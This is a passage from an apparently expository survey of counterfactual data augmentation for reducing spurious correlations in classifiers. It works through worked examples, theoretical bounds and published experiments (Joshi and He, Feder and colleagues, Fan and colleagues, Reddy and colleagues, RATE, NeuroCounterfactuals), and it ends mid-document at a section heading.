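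These losses are much smaller than in the 80% example because the bird itself is a reliable cue and the network had been pretrained. A second experiment trained a network from scratch on small images of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. The animal alone was enough for only about 73% accuracy. When an edit neutralised a cue that had been pointing to the right answer and a misleading cue remained unedited, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. With eight artificial cues and edits to only four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the unedited cues were misleading.

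The eight-cue experiment also shows how a search for attributes can fail. An obvious test is to edit one candidate attribute and count how many predictions change. The eight cues were redundant, so editing one rarely changed a prediction because the other seven outweighed it, and this test found nothing in three of five runs. Alavi's procedure, which instead measures the change in the model's score, found all eight.

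Both methods can only test attributes that a person or program has proposed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, and that benchmarks testing only known shortcuts don't detect this. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, still describes the effects of their interaction as unknown. In Alavi's cat-and-dog images, the sum of the effects of reversing each cue separately almost perfectly predicted accuracy when several were reversed together, but those cues were independent by design, and attributes in natural data may not be.

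### Values and combinations missing from the edits

Editors may know about an attribute and still not produce all its values. Suppose a hospital has six caregivers, and the generator cannot imitate the sixth one's writing style. The augmented training set contains her notes in all six styles, but no other caregiver's notes in hers. If 90% of her patients are ill, 90% of the notes in her style are still labeled ill after augmentation. Her style is then a stronger signal than a note's content, which is right 80% of the time, so the best rule calls all her patients ill. If a new rota sends her only healthy patients, the rule misdiagnoses all of them.

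For a style that is absent from both the originals and the edits, what happens depends on the type of model. Let s be +1 if the content of a note suggests illness and −1 if it suggests health, and let z be the number of blood pressure readings in the note. The edits produce versions with z = 0 and z = 1. Consider a classifier that answers "ill" when this score is positive:

score = s + k · z · (1 − z)

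The second term is zero for both edited values, so every k gives the same augmented risk. With k = 1 and two readings in the note, the score is −1 or −3, and the classifier classifies everyone as healthy. A linear score, s + k · z, would avoid this problem. Since z carries no information about the label after editing, training would set k to zero, and the number of readings would not affect the classifier's output. Neural networks can represent both kinds of function, so perfect behaviour on the edited values doesn't determine what they do on other values.

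A similar problem arises when the edits leave out combinations of attributes. In the example with two spurious attributes, suppose each original gets one copy with the first attribute changed and one with the second changed. Across the three versions, both attributes still match the label about 33% of the time and both contradict it about 5% of the time. When they agree with each other, the odds that they are right are therefore almost 7 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the core feature. The best rule is still the majority vote that was best before any editing, and its error is 100% if both links reverse. Adding a fourth version with both attributes changed removes the problem, but covering every combination of ten two-valued attributes takes 1,024 versions of every example.

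Alavi bounds a trained model's error in a way that makes this limit explicit. The bound adds the model's error on ordinary data to the highest rate at which any one type of edit changes its predictions, with allowances for sampling error and faulty edits. It covers the distributions that the accepted edits can generate and mixtures of them. It does not cover attributes outside the set of edits, two edits made at once, or groups where an attribute's link to the label is reversed. On the bird photographs, the bound was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

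### A core feature that the editors leave alone

Joshi and He illustrate the third problem with a sentence about two children eating pizza. An editor asked to contradict it can change "eating" to "drinking", or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number is the same in sentences with opposite labels, so a classifier learns to ignore it and may then miss a contradiction that depends only on the number.

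Suppose two core features err independently, one matching the label 70% of the time and the other 80%. A rule that follows the better feature is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose editors then flip each text's label by changing only the weaker feature. Across the original and edited texts together, the better feature matches the label only half the time, so the best rule follows the weaker feature and is wrong 30% of the time. Label-preserving edits of the spurious attributes would have left both core features intact.

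The incomplete edits can still help. If the original data also contain a spurious attribute that matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier trained without edits follows that attribute and has a worst-case risk of 100%. The incomplete edits reduce this to 30%. But the classifier trained without edits is still more accurate in any new setting where the attribute matches the label more than 70% of the time, as it probably does in many tests of out-of-domain accuracy.

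Joshi and He's linear model, with its Gaussian core and spurious features of variance 1, also gives a threshold for when incomplete edits do more harm than good. They divide the core feature into a part that the editors change and a part that they leave alone. Let a be the squared norm of the edited part's mean, which measures its share of the core signal, since the squared norm for the whole core feature is 1. In the test data, the spurious feature carries no information about the label. The loss is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and that of the ideal linear classifier, which uses the whole core feature and nothing else:

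loss without edits = 1/6
loss with incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2 · (1 + a))

The two losses are equal at a = 1/2, so edits hurt if they cover less than half of the core signal. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because of an error in their proof. The two parts of the core feature are correlated because both depend on the label. The proof includes this correlation in the loss without edits but omits it from one term of the loss with incomplete edits, which makes the latter too high by a · (1 − a)/(1 + a).

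Calculating the accuracy confirms the corrected threshold. In this model, incomplete edits give an accuracy of Φ(√a) regardless of the spurious feature, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training data | Link as in training | Attribute uninformative | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Edits cover a quarter of the core signal | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
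| Edits cover half | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Edits cover three quarters | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Edits cover all of it | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Edits that cover three quarters of the signal improve accuracy from 76.0% to 80.7% when the attribute is uninformative, although they should reduce it according to the published threshold. Whether edits help also depends heavily on the test. Edits that cover a quarter of the signal give lower accuracy than no edits in two columns of the table, but they raise accuracy by 19 points when the link reverses.

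### Training on one type of edit

Joshi and He tested the idea on the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues' inference data. They sorted the edits by type, including replacing single words ("lexical"), replacing short phrases ("phrase" below), inserting words, deleting words, changing a number or quantity ("quantifier") and changing a negation. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edited copies of that type. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows the average per cent accuracy over five runs on test examples of each type.

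| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on lexical edits or insertions did best on test examples with the same type of edit, and usually did worse than ordinarily trained models on the other types. Training on insertions lowered the score on negation by 14 points, though that test set has only 80 examples. Training on phrase edits transferred better, and Joshi and He point out that this category is broad enough to include word replacements.

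The appendix weakens part of this result. When the researchers repeated the experiment on different samples of the data, lexical edits beat ordinary examples on all six types, by 1 to 7 points. Insertions still did worse than ordinary examples on four of the six, including by 9 points on negation and 4 on lexical edits. In another test, with 7,000 training examples of which only 10% were edits, most of the losses disappeared or shrank to less than a point. The ordinary examples presumably kept the unedited core features useful.

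The same experiment on BoolQ's yes/no questions, where 683 of 9,427 training examples were edits, showed little sign of harm. Lexical edits raised accuracy on every type, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifiers. Negation edits lowered accuracy on two types by 2 to 3 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

Joshi and He then varied the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, and tested on MultiNLI. They began with insertions and added one type at a time, and accuracy rose as they added types. The linear model predicts this, but insertions had transferred worst in the first experiment, so any addition might have helped. Beginning with phrase edits would have been a stricter test.

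Training on edited examples may help a stronger pretrained model less and harm it more. When Joshi and He trained on the inference edits and tested on MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on ordinary examples, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa's accuracy was 70.0% with the edits, compared with 73.8% without them. They attribute the drop to edits of only a few types suppressing the variety of core features that RoBERTa can already learn from ordinary examples.

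### Edits that strengthen a spurious link

Words that editors insert to change the label can become new spurious cues. If editors turned every entailed sentence into a non-entailed one by adding "not", a classifier could get every label right by looking for that word. No real dataset is that uniform, but Joshi and He found that a larger share of hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were labelled as contradictions in the edited inference data than in the original examples.

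They tested the models on examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. On the artificial negation set that Huang and colleagues also used, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary examples and 49.6% after training on an equal number that included edits. On natural MultiNLI examples of this kind, the corresponding accuracies were 63.3% and 55.7%. The second result matters more for practice because these sentences were not built to confuse a model.

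The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and word overlap. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, a larger share were labelled as entailments in the edited data. Editors who had to make a hypothesis follow from a premise may have reused the premise's words. This evidence covers only the data, not the effect on models. On HANS, a challenge set with high-overlap sentences, models trained with and without the edits both scored below 10% on the examples that were not entailments, so the test couldn't show whether the edits had made the models worse.

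### Recovering the unedited core features

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the loss of unedited core features "myopia". They analyse it with a different linear classifier, measuring the angle between its weights and those of an ideal classifier. In the setting of Joshi and He's example, Fan and colleagues' formulas also imply that the edited data are better than the original data only if the edits cover more than half of the core signal. They use this to explain why edits helped more with sentiment than with inference. A review's sentiment depends on relatively few kinds of feature, so edits cover most of them, while inference can depend on many.

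Their remedy adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α · (invariance penalty) + β · (alignment penalty)

The invariance penalty, taken from invariant risk minimisation, is computed with the originals and the edited copies as two separate environments. It is large if rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in either environment, so training with it favours features that are equally useful in both. The idea is that the originals contain information about unedited core features that is obscured when the two sets are combined.

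The alignment penalty compares each original sentence with its edited copy. It splits the model's representation of each sentence into a component that affects the predicted label and an orthogonal component that doesn't. It penalises any difference between the two sentences' orthogonal components, which Fan and colleagues use as a stand-in for the spurious features.

The table gives the average percentage accuracy on new domains for models trained on the original data, on the human-edited data, and on the human-edited data with both penalties. For sentiment, the new domains are SST-2 film reviews, Amazon and Yelp, and for inference they are the two parts of MultiNLI.

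| Task | Model | Originals only | With edits | With edits and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| Sentiment | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Inference | BiLSTM | 35.5 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Inference | BERT | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The penalties helped every model, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. Some of these gains are close to the roughly one-point variation between runs that Joshi and He saw on MultiNLI, and Fan and colleagues' tables don't show how much their results varied between runs. The largest gains in the paper, 5.0 and 5.9 points, came from RoBERTa trained on automatically edited reviews. But those edits had reduced its accuracy from 90.3% to 83.8% and 81.6%, so even with the penalties it was less accurate than when trained on the originals alone.

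Fan and colleagues also looked at which sentences the edits had made harder to classify. One film review reads "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A model trained on the original reviews gave the correct positive label a probability of 99%, while a model trained on edited reviews as well leaned slightly towards negative. With the penalties, the probability of the positive label was 78%. Editors mostly change words and keep the sentence structure, so structure may be a core feature that label-flipping edits suppress. The paper presents five such sentences, chosen to illustrate the point.

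In the linear model, the invariance penalty can't identify the core features that the edits leave out. Unedited core features and unedited spurious attributes both match the label in the originals and contradict it in the copies. No penalty that uses only these two sets can tell them apart, and any method that restores weight to one is likely to restore weight to the other.

Fan and colleagues show that a weighted average of the classifiers trained on the original and edited data is closer to the ideal classifier than either is alone. If the edits cover half of the core signal in Joshi and He's model, the best such average raises accuracy from 76.0% to 79.3% when the spurious attribute is uninformative. When the attribute's link to the label reverses, the average's accuracy is 65.8%, ten points below that of the classifier trained on the edited data. The gains in new domains may therefore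 come with higher worst-case risk, which these experiments did not measure.

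## How do errors in the edits weaken the protection?

Edits can cover the right attribute and still be wrong. Four kinds of error affect the rule that a classifier learns:

- An edit can leave the attribute as it was, so part of the old link survives.
- It can change a core feature while the label stays the same, which teaches the classifier to discount real evidence.
- It can change some other property along with the attribute, and this can create a link that the original data never had.
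- The generator can leave a recognisable trace in every copy, which lets a classifier treat copies and originals differently.

The 80%/95% example can illustrate all four. The attribute is the caregiver, and the core feature is a finding in the note. Half the patients are ill, including 95% of caregiver A's patients and 5% of caregiver B's. Notes mention the finding for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The augmented set contains every original note and one copy of each in the other caregiver's style.

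### Edits that leave the attribute unchanged

Suppose an attempt to rewrite a note in the other style fails with probability q, and failures occur at random. The style matches the diagnosis in 95% of the originals, 5% of the successful copies and 95% of the failed ones. Its share of matches in the whole augmented set is

½ · 0.95 + ½ · [(1 − q) · 0.05 + q · 0.95] = 0.5 + 0.45q

A classifier that outputs only a label follows the finding as long as the style matches the diagnosis in less than 80% of the augmented training examples, which holds for edit failure rates up to 2/3. Its worst-case risk is 20% up to that rate and 100% beyond it. The threshold is lower when the core feature is weaker. If the finding matched the diagnosis only 60% of the time, the classifier would follow the style once the failure rate passed 22%.

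A classifier that outputs probabilities relies on the style at any failure rate above zero. The table shows the probability it gives to the diagnosis that the finding suggests. The correct probability is 80% in every row.

| Failure rate q | Style matches the diagnosis | Probability if the style agrees | Probability if the style disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 82.7% | 77.0% |
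| 30% | 63.5% | 87.4% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 91.3% | 60.3% |
| 2/3 | 80% | 94.1% | 50% |
| 100% | 95% | 98.7% | 17.4% |

These shifts matter when a decision depends on a threshold other than one half. Suppose a doctor orders a test whenever the probability of illness exceeds 30%. A patient without the finding has a 20% probability of illness and should not get the test. But once q passes 29%, the classifier estimates a probability above 30% for such a patient if the note is in A's style, so whether the patient gets tested depends on which caregiver wrote the note.

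An editor with a reliable test for the attribute can find the failed copies and discard each one together with its original. This removes the link between style and diagnosis, because every remaining patient then has one note in each style. However, the remaining patients may be unusual if some kinds of note are harder to rewrite. Discarding only the failed copies doesn't remove the link. At a failure rate of 50%, the style would still match the diagnosis in 65% of the remaining notes.

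### Edits that change the core feature

Random damage to the core feature does fairly little harm. Suppose every edit changes the style correctly, but 20% of edits also add or remove the finding by mistake. The best rule still follows the finding, as it would at any damage rate below 100%. The estimated probability that the diagnosis matches the finding becomes slightly wrong, at 72% when the style agrees with the finding and 77% when it disagrees. The classifier counts the style slightly against the diagnosis it normally accompanies, because the damage occurs only in the copies, where the style usually contradicts the diagnosis.

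Damage is more serious when it occurs mainly with one value of the attribute, as with the invented blood pressure readings in Feder and colleagues' example. In the two-caregiver hospital, suppose the generator adds the finding to half of the notes that lack it whenever it writes in A's style. Most of the healthy patients' notes in A's style are copies, so 58% of these patients' A-style notes now mention the finding, compared with 20% in reality. In the augmented data, a patient whose A-style note mentions the finding therefore has a 58% probability of being ill, but the true figure is 80%.

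If the generator adds the finding to more than 80% of such notes, the best rule for notes in A's style reverses. The classifier then labels A's patients healthy when the finding is present and ill when it is absent. This pattern appears in no real caregiver's notes, and it gives the wrong label for 80% of A's real patients.

### Side effects and traces of the generator

Suppose the generator makes neither of these errors but shortens notes when it changes A's style to B's, and keeps their length when it changes B's style to A's. Length had no link to the diagnosis in the original data. In the augmented set, every short note is an edited copy of one of A's notes, so 95% of short notes describe ill patients. Every normal-length note in B's style is an original by B, and 95% of those describe healthy patients. The best rule predicts illness for short notes and health for normal-length notes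 in B's style, and uses the finding only for notes in A's style.

This rule is wrong on 12.5% of the augmented set, so it looks better than the minimax classifier, which is wrong on 20%. On real notes, the rule calls all of B's patients healthy. If a new rota sends the ill patients to B and the healthy ones to A, the rule misclassifies every ill patient and 20% of the healthy ones, a risk of 60%.

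It is even worse if the edits leave a trace in all copies, whatever the direction of the edit. As with label-flipping edits, the classifier can then predict the label that the style suggests on originals and the opposite label on copies. Every real note looks like an original, so the classifier follows the style on all of them, and its worst-case risk is 100%.

### What Lemma 2 bounds

Feder and colleagues' second lemma puts a limit on the damage from inexact edits. For a classifier h chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

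R(h, P_bal) ≤ (error on the augmented set) + √(log(1/δ) / N) + (1/K) · Σ_c d₁(edited notes for c, true notes for c) + λ_aug

The left side is the error rate on the balanced distribution, and the right side has four terms.

The first term is the share of original and edited notes that h gets wrong, which anyone can compute. The second is the sampling margin, about 5.5 points for 1,000 notes and δ = 5%. The margin must be larger for a classifier that training selects from a large family, because training tends to pick rules that happen to fit the sample.

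The third term averages a distance over the K caregivers. For caregiver c, the distance is between the distribution of the generator's notes in c's style and the distribution of notes that c would have written about all the patients. This distance d₁, called total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of notes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

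Feder and colleagues suggest estimating such distances from validation data. An evaluator would compare edited notes in c's style with c's real notes about patients with similar records. This works only if c treated patients of that kind.

Total variation counts every difference between edited notes and true ones, including harmless differences. If a detector can tell the two apart with accuracy d, the distance is at least 2d − 1. BERT distinguished revised film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, and the same accuracy here would mean a distance of at least 0.55. The bound would allow an error rate 55 points above the measured one, even though training on those reviews improved accuracy in most tests. The proof also works with a weaker distance that counts only differences that classifiers in the family can detect, which gives a tighter bound.

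The distance compares the texts without their labels. If a generator gave every patient a perfectly written note about another, randomly chosen patient, the distance would be zero because the notes as a collection would have exactly the right distribution. But the notes would carry no information about the diagnoses attached to them.

That failure can show up only in the last term, λ_aug, which the paper defines in two ways. In the main text, it is the balanced error of the classifier that is best on the augmented data, minus the balanced error of h*, the minimax classifier of Lemma 1. This difference is zero when the edits are exact. In the appendix, λ_aug is the sum of h*'s error on the augmented data and its error on the balanced distribution.

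The proof supports only the appendix version, and the version in the main text fails in a small example. Suppose a generator rewrites every note and gets the finding wrong for a random third of patients. The finding then matches the diagnosis in 60% of the rewritten notes, and half of the notes still contain the finding. The distance is zero, and following the finding is still the best rule, so the main text's λ_aug is also zero. But a rule that predicts the opposite of the finding errs on 60% of the rewritten notes and 80% of the true ones, which is more than the bound allows.

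In the appendix version, the λ_aug term remains in the bound even when the edits are exact. In the 80% example, h* errs on 20% of both distributions, so λ_aug adds 40 points to the bound. We also can't measure λ_aug from the augmented data, because it depends on h* and the balanced distribution, which are both unknown. In practice, someone has to read a sample of the copies and check that each label still applies.

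The lemma also bounds only the balanced error, which is an average over caregivers, and worst-case risk can be up to K times as large. Multiplying the bound by K cancels the 1/K in front of the distances, so each caregiver's distance is added in full. If a generator imitates nine of ten caregivers perfectly and has a distance of 0.3 for the tenth, the third term adds 3 percentage points to the bound on balanced error and 30 to the bound on worst-case risk.

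### An experiment with deliberately corrupted edits

Feder and colleagues compared editing with reweighting in a simulation where they knew the true counterfactuals, so they could corrupt the edits in a controlled way. Each example had one of two labels and one of eight attribute values. Its input was 10 numbers centred on a point that depended on the label and 300 numbers centred on a point that depended on the attribute. An exact edit moved the 300 numbers by the difference between the centres of the old and new attribute values. The corrupted edits moved them only a random fraction of that distance, and the researchers set the average fraction.

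Errors in the edits did more damage when the attribute was more strongly linked to the label. Edits that covered only a fifth of the distance on average still beat reweighting with 600 training examples. They did worse than reweighting in a second run with a strong link and up to about 2,000 examples, where the accuracy from corrupted edits levelled off. The highest accuracy in that run was 84.9%, from edits that covered 30% of the distance. A classifier given only the 10 core numbers reached 93.4%.

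Much of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. If edits cover 30% of the distance, averaging over the eight versions of each example shrinks the difference between the two labels' average spurious features by only 30%. The classifier can still use the other 70%, however many examples it sees. The edits may still help by spreading out each example's spurious features, which makes those features a noisier guide to the label. All these accuracies are for the balanced distribution, so the worst-case figures would be lower.

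### Editors who assume the likeliest author

The failures described so far come from poor execution, but a skilled editor can also produce too little variation, as in Mouli and colleagues' example of the sarcastic reviewers. They use the term "context-guessing machine" for any person or program that edits a text as if the most likely value of the attribute were certain.

Judea Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps. Abduction uses the text to estimate the probability of each possible set of background conditions. Action sets the attribute to a new value. Prediction then works out what text each background would produce. For example, abduction might assign a positive review a 90% probability of coming from a sincere fan and a 10% probability of coming from a sarcastic critic, whose counterfactual review would be neutral. An editor who guesses that the writer is a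 sincere fan leaves out the critic's neutral review.

The proof that such edits do not guarantee counterfactual invariance has two parts. The first shows that every text a guessing editor can produce is also a possible true counterfactual. Training on the edits may therefore impose too few constraints on the classifier, but it never requires the classifier to treat two texts alike when it shouldn't.

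The second part gives a case where errors in the edits weaken the protection. The "text" is a number, x = z + 2u. The spurious attribute z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and u, which describes the author, is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. So x can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. If x = 1, either z = −1 and u = 1, which has a probability of 20%, or z = 1 and u = 0, which has a probability of 10%. The editor assumes the more likely explanation, changes z to 1 and writes 3. By the same reasoning, the editor changes −1 to −3.

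Training on these edits makes the classifier give the same answer for 1 and 3, and the same answer for −1 and −3, but the two pairs can still get different answers. Switching z can then change the answer for the 20% of authors with u = 0, who write 1 or −1 depending on z. Full invariance would therefore require one answer for all four numbers. Without any edits, switching z could change the answer for every author, for example if the classifier grouped 3 with −1 and 1 with −3. The guessed edits reduce the share of authors whose answer can depend on z from 100% to 20%, and those 20% are the authors the editor misreads.

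The review example is less clear-cut than the numerical one. In this population, only sarcastic fans write neutral reviews, so an editor who starts from one knows what kind of author wrote it and writes the positive version. If the data contained the same review in a neutral and a positive tone, the edits would link all three tones. Real datasets rarely contain the same review twice, and neutral reviews are only 5% of this population, so the protection depends on how well the classifier generalises from a few neutral reviews to the rest.

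The remedy is to give editors several plausible contexts, either by sampling them according to their probability given the text or by listing every likely one. Sampling would produce a neutral version for about one positive review in ten, while listing would produce one for each. Either way, someone has to know that sarcastic reviewers exist and how they write. The paper has no experiment with human editors, so it doesn't show how much this error matters in practice.

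### Generators trained on confounded data

A language or image model that learns what an attribute looks like from the training data can also learn whatever is correlated with it there. In the two-caregiver hospital, a model that learns A's style from A's notes sees mostly ill patients, so 77% of its examples mention the finding, compared with 50% if A treated everyone. The model learns the conditional distribution of notes given A, but the edits should follow the distribution under the intervention that assigns every patient to A.

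*DoubleGen* (2025) describes the same problem for faces and medical records. An image model trained only on photographs of smiling people over-represents other attributes that go with smiling, so its pictures don't show how the whole population would look if everyone smiled. A model trained only on the records of treated patients produces outcomes that are too pessimistic. The paper's method corrects for this if the data include every variable that affects both the attribute and the outcome.

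Giving the generator the diagnosis as well as the caregiver removes the bias in principle, because on the clinical graph A's notes about healthy patients look the same under every rota. But the generator then has to learn from rare combinations, such as A's notes about healthy patients, which make up only 25 of 1,000 original notes. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) make this point for images in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, where a stronger spurious link makes it harder to generate the counterfactuals that would break it.

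The dataset consists of coloured handwritten digits in which almost all red digits are 7s. The method trains a network to turn the few red digits that aren't 7s into red 7s, then applies it to digits of other colours to produce, for example, a green 7. The network is trained only on red digits, so it has to generalise to colours it wasn't trained on. Two additional networks help it do this by penalising it for keeping the old digit or changing the colour.

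The method raised accuracy on photographs of blond men, a rare group in a celebrity dataset, from 70.6% to 79.6%. Adding 1,000 images from an older generator, which builds images from separate shape, texture and background networks, gave only 69.3%. Reddy and colleagues report that accuracy fell further when they added more. Images from a poor generator can therefore lower accuracy.

A follow-up, *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), compared several generators with simpler methods. The researchers state that conditional generators, which produce an image for a requested label, need unconfounded data, so they trained theirs on the part of the training set where the spurious link did not hold. Those training images could also be used for reweighting without a generator, by repeating them until there were as many as in the original data.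 The table shows average accuracy in per cent on test images without the link. The first three columns cover handwritten digits whose colours or textures matched the digit in 95% of training images, and the last covers the hair-colour task on celebrity photographs.

| Training data | One colour | Two colours | Textures | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
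| Originals, reweighted | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| With images from separate shape, texture and background networks | 42.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 72.9 |
| With images from CycleGAN, which translates between two sets of images | 68.8 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 90.5 |
| With images from a conditional GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| With images from a conditional variational autoencoder | 69.3 | 51.6 | 31.9 | 91.3 |
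| With images from a conditional diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

Only the diffusion model beat reweighting, and it did so on all four tasks. CycleGAN and the conditional GAN scored below ordinary training on every task. This suggests that a good enough generator can get more out of the rare examples than reweighting can, and that a weaker one makes poor use of them. But small gaps in the table are not very reliable, because the 2022 paper describes the same one-colour digits and reports 46.4% for ordinary training, compared with 69.8% here.

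CutMix, a common technique, pastes patches of one image into another. A patch keeps the digit's shape together with its colour, so the spurious link survives in every copy, as it would at a failure rate of 100%. Accuracy with CutMix was 43.7% on the one-colour digits, far below the accuracy from ordinary training.

### Rewriting twice to cancel the generator's trace

Language models tend to clean up text when they rewrite it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. They were studying reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. They wanted to measure how much an attribute such as length or sentiment affects the score when everything else stays the same.

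Comparing the original with its rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the generator's tidying. Reber and colleagues therefore run the rewrite through the generator again to restore the original attribute value, then compare the two rewritten versions. The tidying affects both, so it cancels out of the difference.

The researchers tested this on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change a review's score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to remove the initial vowel but also removed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points,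 while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The theorem behind the method has two assumptions. The first is that the generator's unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions of the edit, which fails for the generator that shortens notes only when it imitates B. The second is that the effect of these changes on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else, which fails if a model penalises typos more in negative reviews than in positive ones. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, and don't claim that real rewrites always meet them.

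Double rewriting also increases the error from failed edits. If each edit fails to change the attribute with probability q, a single rewrite multiplies the measured effect by 1 − q. A double rewrite shows the effect only if both edits succeed, so it multiplies the effect by (1 − q)². At a failure rate of 10%, the measured effect shrinks by 19% instead of 10%.

The method evaluates finished models, and it suits the rate of changed predictions, where an evaluator wants to know whether a classifier reacts to the attribute or to the generator's polish. It might also work in training. Feder and colleagues keep the original note for its actual author, so a note without the generator's trace is always an original. Replacing each original with its double rewrite would put the trace on every note and leave the classifier fewer differences to go by. But the classifier would then learn only from polished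 text and be used on real notes, typos included, and it might still be able to tell one rewrite from two.

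## Can language models replace human editors?

Automatic editors are cheaper than the crowd workers whom Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per film review, but label-flipping edits are hard to get right. The program has to change everything that bears on the label and keep the rest, and most programs tested so far often left in text that supported the original label.

### Antonyms and style transfer

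The simplest method swaps words. Wang and Culotta, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), identify the words that cause a text's label, replace each with an antonym and give the new text the opposite label. This ignores context. *NeuroCounterfactuals* gives the example of a positive game review that begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast". The method changes the first word to "Fortunately" and adds the review to the training set as negative, though it is still positive.

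Style-transfer methods train a model to change a text's sentiment while keeping its content. One method from 2018 deletes the phrases that express the old sentiment, retrieves phrases that express the new one, and generates a sentence combining them with the remaining text. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues used this method and three others to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. They trained four kinds of classifier on the original and rewritten reviews, and tested them in new domains. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

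| Training data | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Originals and human edits, 3,400 in total | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2017 method | 78.4 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2018 method | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2019 method | 77.2 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Originals and style transfer, 2020 method | 71.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 |

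Style transfer gave better results than the same number of originals in only 8 of the 48 comparisons across all four classifiers, although the paper states that it often did so. Six of those 8 were on tweets. Human edits beat the originals and every style-transfer method in every comparison. Poor edits can be much worse than none, since the 2018 method lowered BERT's score on Amazon reviews by 18 points.

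### Controlled generation

*NeuroCounterfactuals* writes a new sentence instead of changing words in the old one. The method uses two copies of the language model GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned, one on positive sentences and the other on negative ones. For each original, a program picks out phrases that name concepts, such as "movie" and "plot devices", which rarely carry sentiment. The GPT-2 copy with the opposite sentiment then searches for the sentence y with the highest value of

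(probability of y) − λ · (number of required phrases missing from y)

where λ is large. In one version, the new sentence also has to begin with the longest neutral opening of the original. For the game review, this version kept the opening about renting a Dreamcast but ended with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over 30 runs, after training on single sentences from IMDb reviews. The contrast sets are IMDb test reviews that experts edited to change the label.

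| Training data | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| With antonym edits | 77.1 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| With controlled generation | 78.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| With human edits | 81.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 95.2 |

Controlled generation led human edits by only 0.6 points on Yelp and 0.3 on Amazon, no more than the usual variation between runs. Human edits led by 2.5 points on tweets and 4.4 on the contrast sets. The human-edited training set was also the largest, but with 2,203 edits from each source, human edits still led by 1.6 points on tweets and 2.8 on the contrast sets.

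Controlled generation had a clearer lead over human edits on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, scoring 92.3% against 89.7%. The GPT-2 models had learned from SST-2, including its test sentences, so that result is hard to interpret. The classifier probably never saw the test sentences, but it learned from text those models generated.

The researchers checked 50 edits from each method by hand. Only about half of the edits with the neutral opening changed the sentiment, and the antonym method and a similar word-replacement method did worse.

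### Retrieve, then edit

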